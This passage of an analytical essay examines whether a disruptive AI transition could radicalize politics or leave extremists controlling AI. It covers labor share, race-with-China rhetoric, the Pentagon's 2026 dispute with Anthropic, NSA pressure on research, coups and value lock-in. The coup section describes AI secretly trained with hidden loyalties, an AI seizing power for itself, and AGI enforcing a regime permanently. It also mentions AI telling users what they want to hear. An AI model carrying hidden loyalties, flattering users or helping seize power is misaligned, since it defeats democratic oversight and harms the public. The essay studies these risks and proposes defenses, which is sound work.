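Parties also differed over solutions. Support for adopting and investing in AI made up 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Compensation for workers, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours or a basic income, made up 2.3%. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the public cares about how fast AI spreads and what limits it should have, as well as about compensation.

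These speeches are not enough to predict who would gain votes if AI caused large job losses. Trump gained support in areas with more robots even though he said little about robots, so the radical right could benefit from AI without opposing it. Parties can also change position quickly, as the AfD did on pandemic restrictions. But Hungary's indebted households turned to Jobbik partly because it offered them specific help when the larger parties did not. For now, the radical left comes closest to offering such help to workers who fear AI, and mainstream parties could still offer their own.

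### A falling labor share without a slump

The American economy is growing fast while workers' share of income shrinks. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Business investment in AI was one reason for the upward revision. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

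AI is not necessarily the main cause. Frey and colleagues noted in 2018 that another measure, the labor share of income, stayed around 64% for decades after the Second World War and has trended downward since the 1980s. That decline began long before generative AI was in wide use.

None of the crises in the main election studies looks like this. Banking crises and the Great Depression brought falling output and often mass unemployment, and inflation surprises reduced what wages could buy. A smaller share of a growing economy can still mean higher pay. If real income grew by 4% in a year and labor's share fell from 50.5% to 49.6%, total real pay would change by a factor of

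1.04 × (49.6 ÷ 50.5) ≈ 1.02,

a rise of about 2%. That gain could still go mostly to a few well-paid employees.

Industrial Britain is a closer match. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 14%, according to the estimates that Frey and colleagues prefer. Working hours rose by about 20%, so hourly pay probably fell, while the share of income going to profits doubled. Some economic historians are more optimistic about wages, especially after 1820. Workers responded with petitions and riots, but most of them couldn't vote, so the period offers little evidence of what a modern electorate would do.

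More recently, in the United States, productivity grew by 64.9% from 1979 to 2013, while hourly compensation for 80% of the workforce grew by only 8.2%. For most of that time, voters alternated between the two main parties without electing an anti-establishment president. Trump won after more than three decades of this gap, but also after a banking crisis and years of competition from China, so his victory isn't a clean test of the gap's effect on voting.

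If Kurer is right that relative decline matters more than hardship, a falling labor share could help populists even while wages rise. The inflation study by Federle and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since extremists and populists seemed to gain less when wages kept up with prices. But neither study measured the labor share, and people may not notice it falling unless they can see others pulling ahead.

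A boom at least leaves governments with more money than a slump does to help people who lose out. Firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so they can help pay for redistribution, Colantone said, according to Bocconi University. It is unclear whether governments will use the money this way, since legislators have rarely mentioned compensation when discussing AI and work.

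## The AI race presented as a security threat

American officials and AI company leaders often describe AI development as a race against China that the United States must win. Wars and terrorist attacks have sometimes strengthened governments and hardliners. People who believe the AI race is just as dangerous might react similarly, even though no attack has occurred.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

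The theory of securitization comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They kept the traditional view that security is about survival, but asked how people come to see an issue as a matter of survival. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they applied this approach to five areas: military, political, economic, societal and environmental.

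In securitization, a speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or a way of life. If an audience accepts the claim, leaders can then break the normal rules and take emergency measures, according to E-International Relations. By the 1998 book's definition, securitization succeeds once leaders could justify such measures, even if they never take them.

A government can securitize a threat whether or not it is real, and it can fail to securitize a deadly one. Buzan and colleagues generally regard securitization as a failure of ordinary politics because it cuts debate short.

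The theory is vague about who the audience is. When Donald Trump declared a border emergency in 2019, he securitized migration if the audience was his supporters or the officials who carried out his orders, but not if it was Congress, which voted against him. The same problem comes up with AI.

### The three steps in the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explicitly presented the AI race as a security threat in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. In the race to build it, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AI project of its own by 2027 or 2028.

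In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also treated AI as a grave security threat, but they warned against a government crash program. They argued that China would not passively watch the United States build AI that could dominate it, and might sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even bomb data centers. They wanted both countries to use their vulnerability to such attacks as a deterrent, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

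The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Chinese official statements are usually less dramatic. China's 2017 AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of leading the world by 2030. But in 2023 the government proposed international cooperation on AI and objected to exclusive groups that hold other countries back. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, so this position suits its interests and is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

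It is harder to tell whether an audience has accepted the threat. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives often invoked hostile competition between countries. One chief executive warned Congress against adopting regulations like China's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language in the companies' advice on the Action Plan. It argues that this framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

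The government may not fully believe the companies, despite their enthusiasm. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The government would be unlikely to allow this if it thought its survival depended on beating China, because the chips would help China catch up.

The measures that followed also did not fit the theory. Until 2026, American politicians mostly used the race as a reason to regulate less, which left power with the companies. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The closest thing to an emergency measure was Trump's promise to use his energy emergency declaration to speed up approval of power plants for AI data centers.

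### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. It could make other countries feel insecure and make it harder to discuss safety openly. If a real race followed, developers would be tempted to skip precautions, and the winner could end up with too much power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and that American claims of such a race could provoke one.

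Something like this happened during the Cold War. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The United States was actually ahead, but it expanded its missile force, and the Soviet Union later built up its own.

Whether rhetoric can cause a race depends partly on what each side stands to gain. Suppose that mutual caution is worth 3 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, a race between both is worth 1, and being cautious while the other races is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the other country will be cautious, caution is the better choice when

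3p > 2p + 1(1 − p),

which means when p is above one half. Race rhetoric can then be self-fulfilling, because it lowers each side's estimate of p. But if racing alone is worth 4, racing is better whatever the other side does, and calmer language alone won't help. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest in the first case, while Aschenbrenner's belief in a decisive advantage fits the second.

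The main reply to the critics is that the rivalry is real. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Geo News, says some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. This shows that Chinese companies are close competitors, but not that China's government is trying to win a race to superintelligence.

Another reply is that treating AI as a security matter can make governments more careful. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead over China partly to allow time to make AI safe, and he wanted companies to guard their secrets much better. Rivals who fear each other also sometimes agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear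 weapons. These examples suggest that restraint is realistic, but they don't show that it is more likely than escalation.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Trump administration acted against Anthropic, an American AI company, using a legal power that Congress had created to deal with sabotage by adversaries (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

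The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. Otherwise, he might label it a supply chain risk, or declare it essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without them. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to the country while the second treats it as indispensable.

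On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, accusing the company of endangering troops. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The law he relied on doesn't authorize him to exclude a company from other agencies or to make all contractors cut ties with it.

This looks like securitization, but with Anthropic presented as the threat. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China in the posts announcing these measures, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about rhetoric on the AI race.

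Federal agencies accepted the measures at once, and several cut off access to Claude within days. The courts were divided. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and the judge concluded that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael told its chief executive in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

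On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

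The government's supporters think the executive should have this power. The America First Policy Institute argues in a brief, summarized in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold crucial technology is a risk even if it means no harm. That is a reasonable argument for buying AI from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch, but it is a much weaker argument for telling other companies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

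The appeals ruling has moved power toward the executive, at least for now. Hegseth and Michael, who took a hard line, were already in office, so hardliners did not replace moderates. The government's fear of Anthropic also seems to have been limited. By April, the National Security Agency was using the company's new model, Mythos, according to news reports cited by the California court.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

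The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, has influenced AI companies with much less publicity. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal it.

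VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies complied. The Reuters report carried by Geo News says all three did, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's largely halted in November. It also says the NSA is considering further rules, which might require researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency a first look at important findings, and make companies limit what customers can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

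On December 2 the NSA called Anthropic and OpenAI's discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

The companies replied on December 5 with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

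The NSA's request is the best evidence from 2026 that security framing can lead to caution. Keeping the methods secret gives banks, governments and others time to switch to newer encryption that the discoveries don't affect. Fear of China was a reason to slow down here, but it is also an argument against the pause. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months when China might be only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that foreign companies would do the research instead.

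The request also increased the executive's influence over AI, apparently without a new law or a declared emergency. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of the government's approach to encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research.

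Most of this information comes from anonymous sources, so the extent of the NSA's control is uncertain. Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. Anthropic could challenge Hegseth's designation in court because he had announced it, but outsiders can't easily challenge a private request they don't know about. Nothing in these reports suggests that hardliners gained, and the NSA would have had reason to worry about broken encryption under any president.

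### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's position on AI risk changed several times in the fall of 2026. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. About two weeks later he hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary agreement that would in effect let the industry police itself.

On October 4 Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other members include Michael and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

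Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security issue. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced the choice, since Clayton oversees the agency. But Trump told the task force to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, and he announced no new legal powers. Any shift in power was probably within the executive branch. Michael's seat on the task force gives more influence to one of the officials who confronted Anthropic, though he was an obvious choice as the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

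In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". These statements suggest that competition with China still limits how much public regulation he will accept, even while the NSA restrains companies in private. They don't move steadily toward a harder line.

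### Does race rhetoric make the public more hawkish?

In a 2018 survey experiment for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and gave randomly chosen groups different messages. One was a nationalist message about competing with China, another was about the dangers of an arms race, and a third was about humanity's common interests. The messages had little effect on whether people wanted to invest more in military AI or to cooperate with China, and many people wanted both.

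That experiment doesn't support the idea that race rhetoric easily makes people hawkish, but it can't rule out an effect today. It took place years before most people had used a chatbot, and a short text is a weak substitute for years of speeches and news.

More recent evidence concerns fear of AI itself. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and that people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to support regulation. This second finding is a correlation, and people who fear AI may want quite different policies from people who fear that China will get it first.

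The idea that the race will push voters toward hardliners is therefore mostly an inference from studies of wars and terrorist attacks. Godefroidt found that even actual attacks change attitudes only modestly on average. A race has no victims or frightening pictures. A deadly cyberattack that Americans blamed on Chinese AI would be much more like the events in those studies. In Israel, however, voters became more hawkish after October 7 but still turned against the government that had failed to prevent the attack.

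## Would a disruptive AI transition radicalize those who control AI?

The fear that upheaval from AI would leave extremists in charge of it depends on four claims:

1. The arrival of transformative AI causes a crisis.
2. The crisis brings extremists to power, or makes the people already in power more extreme.
3. Those people have or gain control over AI.
4. AI makes their values hard to reverse.

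Voters could elect extremists who then govern AI, or a government could take control of AI from the companies that build it. The people who already control AI could also become more extreme under threat, or a small group could use AI to seize power. Past elections after crises are evidence mainly about whether voters would elect extremists, and there is no historical evidence on whether AI can make a regime permanent.

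### Would the transition cause a crisis?

Rapid change does not have to cause a crisis. In 2026 the American economy was growing quickly even as workers' share of income fell. The argument requires AI to cause something worse, such as mass unemployment, a financial crash, a deadly cyberattack or a war between the United States and China.

The far right gained a lot after banking crises but little after ordinary recessions. If AI put many people out of work while the banks stayed sound, past recessions suggest a fairly weak reaction. But none of those recessions permanently destroyed whole professions, as AI might.

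Sharing the gains might prevent a crisis, and it might not cost much. Suppose AI raises a country's income from 100 to 150 while workers' share falls from 50% to 30%. Workers' income drops from 50 to 45, and owners' income rises from 50 to 105. A government could make up the workers' loss by taxing less than 5% of owners' income. However, a translator who has lost all her work would need much more compensation than the average worker, and if Kurer is right that people mind losing status, money alone won't satisfy them.

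### When extra votes change who governs

If a crisis raises an extremist party's vote share by 30%, about what Funke and colleagues found for the far right after banking crises, a party on 20% would rise to 26%. In this invented example, only one other party is willing to form a coalition with the extremists, and its size determines whether the extra 6 points change who governs. The table is based on the assumptions that each party's share of seats matches its share of votes and that the extremists take their new votes from other parties.

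| Partner's share | Joint share before the crisis | Joint share after |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35% | 41% |
| 25% | 45% | 51% |
| 35% | 55% | 61% |

The extra votes from the crisis give the extremists and their partner a majority only in the middle row. With the smaller partner, the extremists still fall short, and with the larger one, they would have had a majority without the crisis. If no party will work with them, as in Sweden in 2010, the extra votes don't bring them into government in any of the three cases.

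Elections may also come too late to matter. After past banking crises, the far right's gains took about five years to peak. If AI went from causing mass layoffs to giving its controllers an unbeatable lead within two years, a country that votes every four years would have a 50% chance of holding a scheduled election in between. Even then, some anxious voters might choose familiar candidates because they seem safer. A slower transition would give voters more say but also give extremists more time to organize.

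### Governments and AI companies

Companies build the most capable AI, so elected extremists would still have to get control of it. The pressure that the Pentagon and the NSA put on AI companies in 2026 fell well short of a takeover. But a moderate government could create stronger powers during a crisis and leave them to an extremist successor, as happened with Article 48 in Germany.

Leaving AI with companies is also risky. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could develop cyberweapons and intelligence tools as good as those of states, but without the same democratic checks. A company might gain power over a government without meaning to, if officials came to depend on its AI for critical operations. One critic of Althaus and colleagues argues that if an American company builds superintelligence first, its chief executive or board will by default decide how to use it, so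 the country would no longer be a liberal democracy in any meaningful sense.

Government control could therefore make AI more or less accountable, depending on who governs and whether courts and legislatures can still stop them. A crisis would probably make a government takeover of AI more likely, since it gives officials a reason to act quickly, but those officials would not necessarily be extremists.

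### Do leaders become more extreme under threat?

Research on this question is thin. In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored what leaders wrote and said during five international crises for how many perspectives each text recognized and how well it connected them. Scores were lower in the crises of 1914 and 1950, which ended in war, than in those of 1911, 1948 and 1962, which ended peacefully. Leaders' reasoning became simpler as the 1914 crisis approached its climax, but more complex in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

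Danger therefore doesn't always narrow leaders' thinking. But five crises are a small sample, diplomatic messages may hide what their senders think, and simple reasoning is not the same as extreme views.

US presidents have become both more hawkish and more conciliatory after security crises. Jimmy Carter said that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his view of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office, and he took a much harder line afterward. Ronald Reagan became more conciliatory, publicly calling for more dialogue in January 1984, shortly after a war scare. In his memoirs, he wrote that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. These examples don't show which reaction is more common, and the heads of AI companies may react differently from presidents.

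Groups may radicalize more predictably than individuals. Althaus and colleagues describe "purity spirals", in which members compete to prove their loyalty by taking ever more extreme positions, until anyone who hesitates looks like a traitor. Their examples are the Terror during the French Revolution and Mao's Cultural Revolution. An AI company that believed it was in a race for survival could develop a much milder version if employees who raised doubts left or lost influence. But AI companies need skilled people who can easily find work elsewhere, which gives doubters some leverage, unlike Mao's officials.

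Who gains power may matter more than whether power or danger changes them. Hitler, Lenin, Stalin and Mao were probably fanatics long before they ruled, and success did not soften them. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, sees no reason to assume that a head of state with "really bad values" would become nice after gaining wealth or power. Althaus quotes him in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an early statement of Althaus's concern about fanaticism.

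### AI-enabled coups

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. South Korea's president failed to impose martial law in 2024 partly because some soldiers hesitated. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy military AI systems that obey only the head of state, even when the orders are illegal. A company executive could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to that executive, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to later systems they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons. In the most extreme case, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems working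 to put that person in power.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls such sudden takeovers "snap coups" and points out that political checks would no longer restrain whoever carried one out. The same AI systems could also help a leader dismantle a democracy slowly, for example by looking for legal weaknesses in its constitution. Viktor Orbán did this in Hungary without AI, using lawyers and a two-thirds parliamentary majority.

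Even a small head start in AI could become decisive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth keeps accelerating, the gap between a leader and a follower widens even when both follow the same path. Suppose an economy doubles in the first year of an AI boom, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, going from 1 to 2, 8 and 64. A country that starts a year before its rival will be twice as large after one year, four times as large after two (8 against 2) and eight times as large after three (64 against 8). If both economies doubled every year, the leader would always be twice as large.

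But the plotters might not end up in charge. According to one comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, they would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could no longer easily use people to control it. An AI with its own goals could then take power for itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose defenses such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, inspecting it for hidden loyalties, and making sure no small group has sole access to the most powerful systems.

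A crisis could help plotters by giving them an excuse for emergency powers or for rushing AI into the armed forces. But plotters could seize power without a crisis, and they need not be extremists. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics may be only somewhat more likely than other people to attempt a coup. If AI made it possible to take power through manipulation, with little bloodshed, it could also tempt ambitious people who would never have started a violent revolt. Althaus and colleagues worry most about how much more harm a fanatic would do after taking power.

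### Could fanatics win in the long run?

Fanatics start from a weak position. Althaus and colleagues count only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together, they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, while liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of that output. The three states also have almost no chance of catching up with the leading AI companies, most of which are American.

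Certainty also leads to bad decisions. The Nazis' rejection of "Jewish physics", meaning relativity and quantum mechanics, was one reason their nuclear program failed. The Islamic State spent resources defending a town of little military value because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. Fanatics also have trouble forming coalitions, because they tend to see rival fanatics as enemies and moderates as accomplices of evil. Many talented people flee them, as Jewish scientists fled Germany.

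Fanatical regimes can partly overcome these problems. They can tolerate clear thinking in the fields that matter most for power, as the Nazis did with rockets and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. They can steal technology, which for AI may only mean copying files. They can work together for a while, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years. And they can devote far more to weapons than a democracy would. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its output on its military, although many of its people are malnourished.

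The instability of a rapid AI transition could also produce new fanatical movements. Althaus and colleagues think AI systems could make this worse by telling users what they want to hear or offering each person a version of an extreme ideology that suits them.

Most of fanatics' disadvantages take time to have an effect. Althaus and colleagues therefore think fanatics' prospects get worse the longer it takes to develop AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If fanatics got AGI first, their poor judgment might not have time to ruin them. They could also survive without conquering anyone. Nuclear weapons already help protect North Korea from invasion, and better defensive technology could protect a future fanatical state indefinitely.

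The case for optimism is strong if it concerns today's fanatical regimes, but much weaker if fanatics take over a state that is already powerful. Germany already had an industrial economy and a great scientific tradition when Hitler became chancellor, so the Nazis did not have to build them. A fanatical movement that won control of the American government would likewise start with the world's best AI companies within its reach, and could do a lot of damage before it drove their researchers away.

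### Do the controllers have to be fanatics?

Some critics of Althaus and colleagues think it is a mistake to focus on fanatics. One, a sociologist of Chinese-Indonesian background, argues that confident mainstream ideologies can be just as dangerous because their followers see them as simply rational. In 1965 and 1966, anti-communists in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western governments that presented themselves as defenders of freedom.

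Althaus and colleagues reply that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings and that the Western governments involved were violating liberal principles. Another critic objects that communists make the same excuse when they say Stalin betrayed communism. Althaus and colleagues answer that liberal democracies have a free press, courts and elections to correct their mistakes, whereas Leninism deliberately concentrates power in one party. By their count, democracies were responsible for less than 3% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, and fanatics of all kinds for 69%.

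That record favors democracies, but it may not apply to people who control superintelligence. If they could ignore courts and elections, those institutions would not correct their mistakes as they did past ones. The critics' warning is therefore more convincing for AI than for history.

Another critic blames unequal power rather than ideology, arguing that the Mongols and the European colonial powers killed enormous numbers of people mainly because they could. The critic adds that even a kind ruler's values may change over time, and so would rather spread power widely. Althaus and colleagues respond that wars between states were rare from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any rival, so the values of the powerful must matter too. Both could be right, since bad values do more harm when nobody can resist the people who hold them.

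Even people who worry about the far future could become fanatics. One commenter points out that if trillions of future lives are at stake, a dogmatic person could conclude that any means are justified. Althaus and colleagues share this concern about effective altruism, a movement that includes many people working on AI risk. The head of an AI company who felt certain of saving the world could become such a fanatic without any link to the far right or far left.

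### Can AI make values permanent?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how a dominant government could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It would put this AGI in charge of AI police and soldiers, and store copies of it in several places in case an enemy destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that their goals had stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

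Other methods in the Forethought essay are more speculative. A dictator could live forever as a digital copy and fill the government and the army with more copies. A regime that designed its own population, whether AI systems or children, could make sure everyone supported it and would then not need a secret police. A zealot could alter their own mind so that no evidence would ever make them doubt their beliefs.

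A regime wouldn't need to achieve all this at once. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a short period of secure power turns into a longer one. For example, a government that was safe for ten years could use that time to develop technology that kept it safe for another fifty.

This is the least certain part of the argument. MacAskill says he is not confident that any of these things will happen. Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls this one of the weakest points in his case and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself prove that anyone will lose power permanently. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent also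 has to explain why every means of correcting the problem would fail.

Several means of correction might survive. The enforcement scheme works only if engineers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can do reliably today. The ruling group could split over what the constitution should say, or change its mind before handing over control. Rival countries could interfere. Althaus and colleagues cite a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 74% chance that several powers, not just one, will have transformative AI. But MacAskill notes that a single country could entrench its own regime without dominating the others.

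Trying to persuade a fanatic to reconsider is unlikely to help. Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that fanatical ideologies forbid questioning, so their believers would resist any process of reflection. This could undermine some researchers' hope that AI will serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI that obeyed fanatics perfectly would only make them more effective.

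The same technology could also entrench moderate values, including a democratic constitution, but even that could stop moral progress. If nineteenth-century governments had been able to fix their values permanently, women might still be unable to vote.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Multiplying probabilities for the four claims shows how they combine. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the transition causes a crisis. If it does, there is a 20% chance that extremists come to power or leaders become extreme. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that these people control the most capable AI, and then a 20% chance that they make their values permanent. The overall probability is

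0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01,

or 1%. The table gives a lower and a higher guess for each claim, and the overall probability when only that claim changes.

| Claim | Lower and higher guess | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| The transition causes a crisis | 30% to 80% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Extremists gain power or leaders become extreme | 5% to 40% | 0.25% to 2% |
| They control AI | 30% to 80% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
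| They make their values permanent | 2% to 60% | 0.1% to 3% |

Halving any one of the four probabilities halves the result, so the overall answer depends most on the claim with the widest range of plausible values. That is probably permanence, because nobody has ever observed it, whereas more than a century of elections gives at least a rough idea of how much extremists gain from crises.

The 1% also overstates how much of the risk is due to the crisis, because extremists could gain power without one. Suppose they would have a 10% chance of doing so in a calm transition, compared with 20% in a crisis. Adding the calm transitions raises the total risk to

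(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015,

or 1.5%. If governments could guarantee a calm transition, the risk would fall to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. On these numbers, preventing the crisis would remove only a third of the danger. Making it harder for any small group to control AI, by contrast, would reduce the risk whether or not a crisis occurred.
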